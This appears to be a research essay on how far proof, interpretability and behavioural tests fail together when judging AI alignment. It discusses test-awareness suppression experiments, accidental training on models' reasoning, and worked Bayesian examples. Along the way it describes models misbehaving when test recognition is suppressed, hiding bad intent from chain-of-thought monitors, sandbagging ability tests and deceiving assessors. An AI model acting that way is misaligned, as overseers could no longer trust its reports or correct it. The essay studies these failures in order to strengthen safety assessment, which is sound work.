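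In the first test, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention being tested less often, but only some of these suppressions made it misbehave. Suppressing ten random features at the same strength as the chosen ones caused no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model was not enough to cause it. This control is less informative about the four directions from contrasting prompts, because Anthropic did not match their strength in the same way. Suppressing one of those four led to the file deletion. Anthropic also can't rule out that some directions mixed awareness of tests with ethical behaviour, in which case suppressing them would have weakened both.

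Even under the most effective suppression, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of cases on the first test and more than 40% on the second. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to suppression and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that part of the improvement during training probably came from growing awareness of tests and part was independent of it. In longer automated audits, suppression mostly made the model go along with harmful instructions, and the model did not start pursuing bad goals of its own.

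Without steering, the same features explained little of the variation in the model's behaviour. In 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot, they predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance after Anthropic excluded the responses that mentioned a test. The effect also need not involve deliberate deception, since recognising a test might remind a model of its ethical principles.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with a better control. The random directions now also came from pairs of prompts, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving. Suppressing one of the test-related directions made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions. Rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes stayed near zero.

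The near-zero rates are only modest reassurance, because the suppression was incomplete. Opus 4.6 almost stopped writing about being tested, but another tool that interprets activations still found signs of awareness in many transcripts. That share may be too high, because the tool examined 50 tokens per transcript and one sign was enough for the transcript to count. If it wrongly found a sign at 1% of tokens, independently each time, about 40% of transcripts would count by mistake.

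*Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that another repetition in April 2026 also increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour have again been only modest so far.

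These experiments show how combining kinds of evidence can help. Interpretability revealed that Sonnet 4.5's perfect behavioural score was partly a result of the test itself, which the score alone could not have shown. An assessor might therefore prefer the score measured while the model's recognition of tests is suppressed. But that score depends on researchers having suppressed the right thing, so it is not independent of the interpretability evidence. If a misaligned system recognised tests through a representation that the tools missed, suppression would leave its behaviour unchanged, and its record would look more convincing because it had apparently passed a harder test.

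More realistic tests would weaken the link, but models are getting better at recognising tests. AISI used new methods to make its tests realistic, and Opus 5 spontaneously mentioned being tested in only 9.8% of one set of tests. But when AISI asked it to tell real data from a synthetic copy, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.7. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voice suspicion of tests more often than any other recent Claude model, so Anthropic finds their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Researchers could also record activations during real use, when a system has less reason to suspect a test.

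### Training that rewards favourable-looking evidence

Training can produce good results for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier program that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin, and nobody could tell the difference from its behaviour as long as the coin stayed there.

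Training can also change the evidence that assessors rely on. If a model gets a lower score whenever its written reasoning mentions a bad intention, it may lose the intention or merely stop mentioning it. thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique* quotes OpenAI's 2025 finding that training reasoning to meet specific criteria did not eliminate all misbehaviour and could teach a model to hide its intent. OpenAI recommended against strong pressure of this kind on the reasoning of its most advanced models.

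In 2026 OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally given some of the language models that graded its recent models during training access to the graded models' written reasoning. It found this using a system it had built to scan past training runs. OpenAI gave a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, which published its own assessment. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the affected grader was used to grade 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts at training tasks.

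OpenAI thought the accident was unlikely to have had substantial effects, for these reasons:

- Access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the scores that the graders gave.
- A measure of how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.4 Instant again and found no effect on this measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
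- In experiments that deliberately put pressure on reasoning, the properties OpenAI measured did not change. All but one of the experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model.

Redwood mostly agreed. It estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the concern that the mistake would otherwise have added about using these models. To explain the rest, it described how harm could have gone unnoticed. If GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered the score only then, this would involve just 15 attempts in a million, too few to show up in OpenAI's comparison of graders. But training is so extensive that the model might still learn to stop mentioning those goals, while the rest of its reasoning stayed as easy to monitor as before.

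Redwood thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the training had made the models suppress these or other worrying mentions. OpenAI's staff may have had unpublished information that ruled out this example. Redwood thought the post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing its evidence selectively.

Redwood also thought that a model affected in this way would probably still reveal a harmful action in its reasoning while carrying it out, so a monitor could still catch it. But the model might stop making the occasional remark that reveals a bad goal when it isn't doing anything harmful. Someone assessing the system's goals needs that kind of evidence, so the accident matters more for judging whether the system is aligned than for day-to-day monitoring.

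Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Its system card for Opus 4.6 reported that an error had let reasoning influence the reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a separate error, discovered later, had exposed about 8% of the reasoning to the reward in training for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anyone who relied on the card in February would have underestimated the exposure by a factor of at least 800.

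This cause mainly links failures in two kinds of behavioural evidence, a model's actions and its written reasoning. It can also affect interpretability, because training a model to write about its ethical principles changed the words read from its activations with the Jacobian lens. Training cannot make an invalid proof valid, but a system could learn to satisfy a theorem without serving its purpose.

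Developers can keep some evidence out of training and scan their records to confirm that they did. Redwood warns that this may not be enough, because rewarding a model's outputs can also change its reasoning, and a new model may pick up bad habits from training on older models' text. Anthropic, for example, used reasoning transcripts from earlier Claude models to train Opus 4.6.

### Goals that change after the assessment

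All three kinds of evidence can be right about the version of a system that assessors examined but wrong about the version people use. Dung and Mai cite experiments by Betley and colleagues, who trained language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code and found that the models then behaved badly in many other areas. A developer or customer who trained a model further after its assessment might accidentally cause a similar change. A proof about the old weights would not apply to the new ones, and the earlier interpretability measurements and behavioural tests might no longer be reliable.

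This problem can arise even before release. For Opus 5, the Claude-based investigator examined transcripts mostly from an early snapshot, and AISI tested a pre-release version. The two Sonnet 4.5 snapshots in the suppression experiment show that versions of one model can differ in ways that matter. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that a model's capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. If that happened, an assessor who extended an argument from one model to a larger successor would be wrong about all three kinds of evidence at once.

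Assessors can do more about this cause than about most of the others. They can examine the exact version that people will use and repeat the work after each change. Developers can keep collecting behavioural evidence during ordinary use, and probes take little enough compute to run continuously. A proof has to be redone for the new weights, which may be slow unless a program can calculate the guarantee, as with the small transformers.

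### The same organisation and the same AI assistants

The company that develops an AI system usually produces or commissions all the evidence about it. The company chooses the tests, controls access to the weights and has a commercial interest in a good result. Anthropic says it ran most of its evaluations of Opus 5 in-house. A single misunderstanding within the company, or a fault in shared software, could therefore spoil several kinds of evidence at once.

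Using AI models as evaluators may add to the problem. In Anthropic's white-box analysis of Opus 5, a Claude-based investigator read descriptions of the model's activations, and Claude then grouped the findings for people to review. For Opus 4.6, another Claude model graded signs of test awareness that the model had not put in writing. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that when evaluators come largely from one model family, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

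Anthropic has tested whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. According to *Section 4b*, from the same unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview card, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 raised their scores by less than 0.2 points out of ten, while Haiku 4.5 showed more bias. This is reassuring about favouritism, but a grader unaffected by who wrote a transcript could still overlook the same kinds of deception as the model it is grading.

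Outside assessors help, but they still depend on the developer for access. AISI, METR and a third organisation, Frontier Design, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. After Redwood complained that OpenAI's draft left out crucial information, OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions. But OpenAI did not publish the scale of its training, which is commercially sensitive, so Redwood could not work out how much pressure the accident had put on the models' reasoning. AISI's methods for making tests realistic also came partly from joint research with Anthropic. Assessors would be more independent if they used their own data and graded results with another company's models.

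For proof, which a computer can check, this cause matters mainly in the choice of specification and in the assumptions about the real system.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai have made the most direct comparison so far of how safety methods might fail together. They start from *defence in depth*, the practice of using several layers of protection in case one fails. This practice achieves little if the layers tend to fail under the same conditions.

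Dung and Mai considered seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

- developers are unwilling to pay for it in money or lost performance;
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps;
- systems learn early in training to pretend to be aligned;
- AI systems collude with each other;
- narrow training causes broad misalignment, as in the insecure code experiments;
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it;
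- systems apply what they learned in alignment training to new situations in dangerous ways.

They then used arguments and existing research to decide which conditions affect each technique. These are the totals from their table:

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People score outputs, and training favours those that score well | 5 |
| AI feedback | An AI model scores outputs against written principles | 6 |
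| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger system | 6 |
| Debate | AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change internal representations of concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system without goals of its own explains observations and answers questions | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker systems, and a stronger system learns from the results | 2 |

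Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit the way companies train models now. They share five of the seven failure conditions and differ only on collusion, so using all three may protect developers much less than the number of techniques suggests. Representation engineering has a different pattern of weaknesses. It looks complementary to debate, because dangerous generalisation is the only condition in the table that definitely affects both.

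The totals don't show how likely joint failure is, because Dung and Mai don't estimate how often each condition occurs or how often a technique fails under it. They also chose conditions because they might affect many techniques, which makes overlap more likely to appear. They describe their analysis as exploratory and uncertain.

The text and the table are also inconsistent about iterated amplification. According to the text, systems trained this way may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks the technique as safe from both. If the text is right, the technique has four failure modes rather than two. This affects their advice, because they call iterated amplification promising partly for having so few.

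Dung and Mai's analysis is also hard to apply to a multi-legged argument, because it compares ways to make a system safe and explicitly leaves out safety evaluations. This matters because representation engineering might fail to correct a bad goal even though interpretability could detect it. Their analysis gives some support to Nanda's view that interpretability adds a less correlated kind of protection, but this rests on their judgement rather than on counts of joint failures.

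### How dependent the legs probably are

There are good reasons to expect the three kinds of evidence to fail somewhat independently. A mistake in a theorem has no obvious connection with a model's ability to recognise tests. Interpretability has found things that did not show in models' behaviour, such as Opus 5's assumption that a grader would not care. In the suppression experiments, awareness of tests explained only part of the models' good behaviour. Developers could also remove several of the shared causes of failure by changing how they work.

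But most of this evidence comes from models that do not seem to be systematically trying to deceive anyone. A capable system with a hidden goal might recognise tests, avoid forming plans during them and leave its intentions out of its written reasoning. Both interpretability and behavioural tests would then struggle to detect the goal, and Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts that methods that struggle with the same cases tend to fail together. Proof could avoid some of these problems, but nobody can yet prove much about such a system's goals.

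It therefore seems reasonable to treat interpretability and behavioural evidence as partly independent when a system is careless, and as strongly dependent when it is capable and patient. The ratings below are judgements about current practice, not measurements. The ratings for proof assume that researchers could prove something relevant to the system's goals.

| Common cause | Proof and interpretability | Proof and behaviour | Interpretability and behaviour |
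|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong definition of alignment | Strong link | Strong link | Strong link |
| Interpretability tools that learn from behaviour | Strong if the theorem uses the tool's labels, otherwise none | Strong if the theorem uses the tool's labels, otherwise none | Strong link |
| System can tell testing from use | None if the proof covers every input | None if the proof covers every input | Strong if researchers record activations only during tests |
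| Training rewards favourable-looking evidence | Weak link | Weak link | Moderate link |
| Goals change after assessment | Strong until researchers repeat both | Moderate, because monitoring continues during use | Moderate if both continue during use |
| Same organisation, staff or AI assistants | Moderate, mainly through the specification | Moderate, mainly through the specification | Strong without outside assessors |

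## How three favourable verdicts should change confidence

If a proof, an interpretability study and a set of behavioural tests all favour a system, an assessor has to decide how much doubt is left. Bayes' theorem applies here in the same way as to a test record:

odds of misalignment after = odds before × P(all three pass | misaligned) / P(all three pass | aligned)

The odds are the probability that the system is misaligned divided by the probability that it is aligned. Nobody has measured the quantities on the right for a real AI system, so the numbers in this section are only illustrative.

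Suppose the assessor starts with a 20% doubt that the system is aligned, each leg falsely passes 10% of misaligned systems, and aligned systems always pass. Out of 1,000 such systems, 800 are aligned and 200 are misaligned. The first leg passes all 800 aligned systems and 20 misaligned ones, which reduces the doubt to 20 in 820, or 2.4%. If the legs fail independently, the second leg passes an average of two of those 20 misaligned systems and the third passes an average of 0.2, which leaves a doubt of 0.025%, or about one in 4,000.

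### A floor that more legs cannot lower

Suppose that a common cause makes all three legs pass 5% of misaligned systems, and that the legs are independent for the rest. Each leg still falsely passes 10% of misaligned systems overall, so someone who measured the legs one at a time would notice no difference. But 10 of the 200 misaligned systems now pass all three legs because of the common cause, and only about 0.03 pass because the legs err independently. The probability that a system that passes all three is misaligned is 1.2%, about fifty times what it would be if the legs were fully independent.

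| Favourable legs | Doubt if independent | Doubt with a 1% common cause | Doubt with a 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.45% | 1.30% |
| 3 | 0.025% | 0.27% | 1.24% |
| 4 | 0.0025% | 0.25% | 1.23% |
| Any number | Approaches 0 | Never below 0.25% | Never below 1.23% |

If *m* is the doubt before any evidence and *c* is the share of misaligned systems that the common cause affects, the floor is

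*mc* / (1 − *m* + *mc*)

An assessor who starts with 20% doubt and needs to reduce it below 0.1% therefore has to be sure that common causes affect fewer than about 0.4% of misaligned systems. If the figure is higher, adding legs with the same weakness can't bring the doubt below 0.1%.

A poor leg without that weakness can help much more than another leg that has it. With the 5% common cause, adding a fourth leg that shares it reduces the doubt from 1.24% to 1.23%. Adding a leg that the cause doesn't affect instead reduces the doubt to 0.6%, even if that leg misses half of all misaligned systems.

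The assessor will usually be unsure how dependent the legs are. Suppose they give a 90% chance to the legs being independent and a 10% chance to all three always passing the same misaligned systems. Three passes then leave a doubt of 0.27%, eleven times the figure for independent legs. Almost all of that doubt comes from the 10% chance that the legs pass the same misaligned systems.

### What the assessor can say without knowing the dependence

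A system that passes all three legs must have passed the strictest one, so the share of misaligned systems that pass all three can't be higher than the strictest leg's false-pass rate. This is a case of the *Fréchet bound*, which limits how often several events can happen together, however they are related.

If three legs each pass 10% of misaligned systems, between zero and 10% of misaligned systems could pass all three, so the doubt after three passes is between zero and 2.4%. If the false-pass rates were 5%, 10% and 30%, the doubt would be at most 1.2%, compared with 0.04% if the legs were independent. Lowering that maximum would require a leg with a false-pass rate below 5%, so halving the 30% rate would not change it.

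The guarantee also depends on aligned systems always passing. Suppose each leg independently rejects 10% of aligned systems, while all three pass exactly the same misaligned ones. Doubt is then 2.7% after one pass and 3.3% after three, because the extra legs reject more aligned systems but no more misaligned ones. Littlewood and Wright found a stronger version of this reversal.

### When one leg disagrees

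In practice, each leg will sometimes reject an aligned system, so one unfavourable verdict does not prove misalignment. Suppose each leg independently rejects 5% of aligned systems, and the other figures are as before.

If two methods pass a system and the third rejects it, the probability that the system is misaligned falls from 20% to 4.7% when the methods are independent. But if the two favourable methods always pass the same misaligned systems, the probability rises to 33%. An assessor who went with the majority would be assuming independence without having shown it.

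The assessor should first find out why the leg gave an unfavourable result. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, describe this as accepted safety practice for any undesired result. A test may fail because the testers misread a requirement or made a procedural mistake, but assessors should not dismiss the failure until they know the cause. If the investigation confirms that the system deliberately did something seriously harmful, the verdict of alignment is false, whatever the results from the other legs.

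Investigators can also explain away a real problem. Suppose they wrongly dismiss 20% of the correct alarms from each leg. Each leg's effective false-pass rate rises from 10% to 28%, and three independent passes leave a doubt of 0.5% instead of 0.025%. Investigators who want to release the system and examine only unfavourable results could easily make this mistake.

Requiring all three legs to pass is the cautious rule, but false alarms make it costly:

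| Passes required | Aligned systems rejected | Doubt about an accepted system, independent legs | Doubt with a 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 14.3% | 0.03% | 1.4% |
| At least two | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.4% |

With independent legs, the strict rule reduces the doubt more than twentyfold. With the common cause, it rejects about twenty times as many aligned systems and leaves the doubt about an accepted system almost unchanged. It still lowers the share of misaligned systems accepted from 5.8% to 5.0%, which may justify the extra rejections if releasing a misaligned system would be disastrous.

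### Trying again after a failure

A developer whose system fails may try again, and what a later pass means depends on how they do it. Suppose the developer trains a new model from scratch each time, ignores the verdicts when choosing how to train it, and releases the first model that passes all three legs. More attempts give misaligned models more chances to pass by luck, but the share of new models that are aligned stays the same. If the legs are independent, each batch of 1,000 models contains, on average, 800 aligned models that pass and 0.2 misaligned ones that do. The probability that a passing model is misaligned is therefore 0.025%, whether it is the first model trained or the fiftieth.

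The assessor may still learn about the training method from failures. Suppose the assessor initially thinks the method's rate of producing misaligned models is equally likely to be 5% or 35%. If aligned models always pass, one failure raises the expected rate for the next model from 20% to 31%. If that next model passes all three checks, and a common cause gives a misaligned model a 5% chance of doing so, the probability that it is misaligned is 2.2% rather than 1.2%.

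Repeating an examination on the same system gives a misaligned system more chances to pass. If a leg's mistakes are random from one run to the next, a misaligned system has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. If three independent legs each allowed ten attempts, 28% of misaligned systems would pass all three, and a system that passed all three would have a 6.5% chance of being misaligned.

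Retraining guided by the verdicts is more dangerous still, because it can produce systems with bad goals that the legs can't detect. Suppose each round of retraining has a 30% chance of correcting a bad goal, a 10% chance of hiding it from all three legs, and a 60% chance of leaving the system still failing. If the developer retrains each failing system until it passes, about a quarter of them will end up with hidden bad goals. The probability that a passing system has a bad goal is then 5%, two hundred times the figure for a system that passed on the first attempt. Even if the chance of hiding the goal is only 1% per round, that probability is about 0.7%.

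Testing the legs on systems that nobody had retrained this way would not reveal the problem, so the assessor needs a record of every attempt and what the developer changed after each one. Keeping one leg out of the retraining process also helps. If that leg still missed only 10% of misaligned systems, a pass from it would reduce the 5% doubt to about 0.5%. The developer could use it this way only once, because retraining the system after it failed that leg would make the leg part of the process too.

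### Does varied evidence always confirm more?

Philosophers of science call a more general version of the argument for several legs the *variety-of-evidence thesis*. It says that evidence from different sources confirms a hypothesis more than the same amount of evidence from similar sources, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that this can fail when nobody is sure that the sources are reliable. They discuss the same cases in the chapter "Confirmation" of their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003).

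In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or worthless. A reliable one gives a positive report exactly when the thing it tests for is present. A worthless one gives a positive report with a fixed probability *a*, whatever the truth is. If *r* is the probability that an instrument is reliable, then two positive reports of the same fact from different instruments confirm more than two from the same instrument only if

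2(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) < 1

Suppose the hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, the fact holds exactly when the hypothesis is true, and *a* and *r* are both 20%. One positive report raises confidence to 69%. A second raises it to 84% if it comes from a new instrument, but to 88% if it comes from the same one. A worthless instrument would seldom give two positive reports in a row, so a second one makes it more likely that the instrument works.

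This exception probably does not apply to a verdict of alignment, because a worthless leg is likely to pass most systems and the inequality always holds when *a* is above one half. In that case, adding a different leg is better than repeating the same one.

Bovens and Hartmann's second case is closer to the assessor's problem. One instrument tests several predictions of a hypothesis, and a second positive report can lower confidence in the hypothesis. Suppose the instrument has a 50% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one would give positive reports 90% of the time, whether or not the prediction is true. Each prediction has a 50% chance of coming true if the hypothesis is true, and a 5% chance otherwise. Confidence then rises from 50% to 60% after one positive report but falls to 57% after two, because the instrument now looks more likely to be unreliable. A second positive report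 from a separate instrument would have raised confidence to 68%. An assessor might similarly become suspicious of an interpretability tool that rated every part of a system harmless.

They also consider an instrument whose reliability is connected with the truth of the hypothesis. A leg's reliability may depend on whether the system is aligned if misaligned systems try to deceive it. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a system is aligned and thinks there is an 82% chance that a leg is reliable. An unreliable leg would pass 90% of systems, aligned or not. If the leg's reliability does not depend on whether the system is aligned, a pass leaves a 4% chance that the system is misaligned. If the leg is reliable for 90% of aligned systems but only 50% of misaligned ones, its average reliability is still 82%, but the chance of misalignment after a pass is 10%.

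Other philosophers have questioned the assumption that worthless sources give random answers. Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, assumed instead that they are systematically biased, and found that the thesis then held when he compared complete independence with complete dependence. When he allowed degrees of independence, more independence did not always mean stronger confirmation, but the thesis failed only if the sources were very likely to be unreliable. Claveau and Grenier later found, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2017), that it can fail however likely the sources are to be unreliable. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) lets even reliable instruments make random errors, and in its model the thesis fails in a considerably smaller range of cases.

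A second leg can still be worth adding despite these results. Its value depends on how each leg behaves when it is broken, and the rule "use varied evidence" is too simple to determine that value.

### The objection that the numbers are unfounded

One objection is that an assessor who has no measured false-pass rates is only presenting a guess as a calculation. Graydon and Holloway made a detailed case of this kind against calculating confidence in safety arguments. They examined twelve techniques from fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian belief networks, six used other theories of evidence and one used weighted averages. For nine techniques, they found an example that gave an implausible answer. Two others had no worked example they could reproduce, and the example for the last was unsuitable.

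Researchers tested techniques for scoring how well evidence supports a safety claim, mostly by making small changes to the inventors' own examples so that nobody could blame their choice of inputs. In one modified example, a system had 21 hazards. When the evidence for all of them was good, the claim scored 0.80. When the evidence for one hazard strongly suggested that it was still present, the score dropped only to 0.77, because the good results for the others masked it. When the researchers then counted 19 of the other hazards as one, the score fell to 0.08, although the system and its evidence had not changed.

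Another technique gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe when the analyst was 85% confident that the list of hazards was complete. Lowering the analyst's confidence in the list to 0.1% only reduced the result to 86.4%. A third technique relied on a questionnaire about the people who had compiled a list of hazards. Two completely incompetent engineers could get the top score if they worked separately and someone had recorded their incompetence.

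Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that any of the techniques works in practice. The best evidence they found was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. They found no trustworthy source for the probabilities and weights that analysts must supply, and few of the papers explained how a final figure should affect the decision to put a system into service. They worried that a precise number would make people trust an assessment too much.

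They did not claim that probability theory is wrong, and their examples are consistent with Bayes' theorem. But the three-leg calculation has a serious problem, because an assessor would have to guess the initial doubt, three false-pass rates and the effect of common causes, with no set of real misaligned systems to check those guesses against.

### Checking the logic before the numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby published a method in December 2025 that they say avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. It works upwards through an argument:

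1. Assessors first decide whether the argument is logically sound. Each claim must follow from the claims below it, and the assessors must have answered every objection or shown that it poses a negligible risk.
2. For each piece of evidence, they separate what somebody measured from what it means. A measured claim might be that tests exercised a certain share of the code, and a useful claim that the program has no unreachable code. They estimate the probability of the useful claim given the measured one.
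3. They multiply this by their confidence that the conditions for the inference hold, for example that the testers measured the program that will actually run.
4. When several claims support a larger one, they choose a formula that fits the relation between them.
5. They multiply the result by their confidence that they have chosen the right relation, and repeat the process until they reach the top of the argument.

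The choice of formula matters a great deal. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with three claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence:

| Relation between the claims | Calculation | Combined confidence |
|---|---|---|
| They remove doubts independently | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |
| The strongest already covers the others | Take the highest confidence | 90% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part | Take the average | 85% |
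| All must be true, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| All must be true, and the relation is unknown | Add the doubts | 55% |

They also return to an AI safety case which claimed that a developer would withdraw a dangerous function within a week. The developer would have to detect an attack, revise the safety case and then take the system offline. Each step depended on the one before, so multiplying the confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% gave 22% overall.

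Multiplying the doubts from separate legs, the natural way to combine them, can understate or overstate the remaining doubt. Like Bloomfield and Littlewood's definition of independence, it is too optimistic when each doubt already reflects the assessor's initial confidence. In the example with three independent legs, multiplying the three doubts of 2.4% gives 0.0015%, about a seventeenth of the correct figure.

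The last multiplication can be too pessimistic. In another of their examples, testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis gives 90%. Multiplying the doubts leaves 0.5% doubt, or 99.5% confidence. The assessors are 90% confident that the two methods are adequately diverse, and multiplying by that figure gives 89.5%, which is lower than the confidence from testing alone. If the methods turned out not to be diverse, the assessors could still rely on the better one, and averaging over the two possibilities would give about 99%.

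Bloomfield and Rushby's main reply to Graydon and Holloway is that assessors check whether an argument is sound before they do the calculation. At that first step, they would reject an argument with one hopeless claim among 20 good ones, or a list of hazards that nobody believes to be complete. This is a good answer to the examples of masking, and it also supports the advice to investigate an unfavourable leg instead of averaging it with the others.

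It does not supply trustworthy inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the probabilities in one of their examples were "plucked from the air", and that the relationships among the numbers matter more than the values. They suggest using the calculations to see how changing an assumption affects the result. In that example, an incorrect program passes its tests 33% of the time, but only 13% of the time if the assessors insist on a specification suited to testing. Assessors can use this comparison to find a weakness even though the exact percentages aren't credible.

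The first step is also much harder for an AI system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that justified confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how a system works. They were writing mainly about traditional software and left machine learning to other papers. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, so an assessor who applied their standard strictly could not yet calculate any confidence in a verdict that the system is aligned.

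### Assuming the worst about what the expert has not said

Another response to unreliable numbers is to ask experts for fewer of them. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), ask for only one belief, such as 99% confidence that a system's probability of failure on demand is below 0.0005. They then find the most pessimistic set of beliefs consistent with that one.

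Before any testing, this is the worst case that Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright used. It gives a probability of about 0.0105 that the next demand will fail, twenty-one times the expert's figure. That case allows for a system that always fails, which a single successful demand rules out. After that, the most damaging alternative is a system that fails often enough to matter but rarely enough to have passed the tests so far. After only 50 successes, the worst-case probability of failure drops to 0.000573.

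The worst case never drops below 0.0005, however many successes follow, because the expert has not said that anything better is possible. If the expert gives even a small probability that the system has no faults, a long enough clean record can bring the worst case arbitrarily close to zero. All of this assumes that the demands are representative and that testers notice every failure.

The calculated improvement assumes that a system's chance of failing is the same on every demand. An AI system with a hidden goal may violate this assumption by waiting for a real opportunity to act on that goal. However many tests such a system passed, the assessor could not improve on the untested worst case of about 1%. Similarly, if every misaligned system would misuse such an opportunity, a doubt of 1.2% after three passes is a 1.2% chance that the system would do so.

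### Conclusions that do not depend on the exact numbers

A figure such as 0.025% is unreliable because it depends heavily on the inputs. If the initial doubt is 5% and each of three independent legs falsely passes 5% of misaligned systems, the doubt after three passes is 0.0007%. If the initial doubt is 50% and the false-pass rate is 40%, the doubt after three passes is 6%. Reasonable people could disagree this much about the inputs, and their answers would then differ about nine thousandfold, even if they all agreed that the legs were independent.

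The floor on doubt exists whenever the initial doubt is above zero and a common cause affects some misaligned systems. An assessor doesn't need to know how high the floor is to know that another line of evidence with the same weakness can't lower it. If the common cause accounts for most of the remaining doubt, halving its frequency will roughly halve that doubt. An assessor with only a rough idea of which causes matter most can still use this to decide where to focus.

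Dismissing correct alarms increases the false-pass rate, and so does retraining a system until it passes, if the retraining can hide a misaligned goal without correcting it. Training a new system from scratch after a failure does not change the strength of a pass as evidence, provided that the verdicts play no part in the training and the assessor takes account of what earlier failures show about the method.

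The Fréchet bound gives a useful guarantee only if at least one leg has a credible upper limit on its false-pass rate. Nobody has such a limit for goals that were not deliberately planted. In the worst case, every misaligned system passes all three legs, so three passes leave the assessor with the same 20% doubt they started with. That is probably too pessimistic, since both interpretability and behavioural tests have found real problems. Still, a developer who wants credit for three legs should first try to establish a limit for one.

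An assessor who does not trust any of the probabilities can list reasons for doubt instead. In *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, Graydon describes one such measure, *Baconian probability*, which counts how many of the identified reasons for doubt the developers have eliminated, such as three out of four. That score does not mean a 75% chance of being right, and it can be high even when the most important reason is missing from the list. But a reviewer can see which of the listed doubts remain, which a single percentage can hide.

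## What developers' published safety arguments combine

The main claim in a developer's published safety argument is usually about risk rather than the system's goals. In 2025 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, called for an "affirmative case" about models with misaligned goals. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes the policy as requiring Anthropic to identify the main risks from such models and explain "how we have mitigated these risks to acceptable levels". A developer could meet this requirement for a misaligned model if the model was too weak to do serious harm, or if something would stop it from doing so. An assessor judging whether a system is aligned therefore has to work out which parts of a published argument are about alignment.

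### Inability, control and trustworthiness

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, use a common division of safety arguments:

- *inability*: the system could not cause the harm;
- *control*: the system could cause the harm, but safeguards would prevent it;
- *trustworthiness*: the system could cause the harm, but people can trust it not to.

Only trustworthiness arguments are about goals. Buhl and colleagues sketch an inability argument for a current model, which has to show that the model's chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million per year. Experts decide which abilities would be dangerous, and tests show that the model lacks them. The sketch leaves a margin for a year of better prompting and supporting software, and the developer has to write a new case once improvements exceed that margin.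 Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that it would be sufficient.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is misaligned and a 10% chance that it could cause a catastrophe. If the model's goals and abilities are unrelated, there is a 0.5% chance that it is both misaligned and able to cause one. Evidence that the model lacks the ability has therefore cut the doubt about safety by a factor of ten. The doubt about alignment is still 5%, because a model that can't do much harm may still have bad goals.

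Even the tenfold reduction assumes that misaligned models don't hide their abilities. Some may deliberately do badly on ability tests, as the models in Taylor's sandbagging study did. In this table, the overall doubt about inability is always 10%, but the chance that a misaligned model is able varies:

| Chance that a misaligned model is able after all | Doubt about safety | Doubt about alignment |
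|---|---|---|
| 10% (unrelated) | 0.5% | 5% |
| 60% | 3% | 5% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

In the last row, the ability tests are wrong about every misaligned model, and the inability argument adds nothing.

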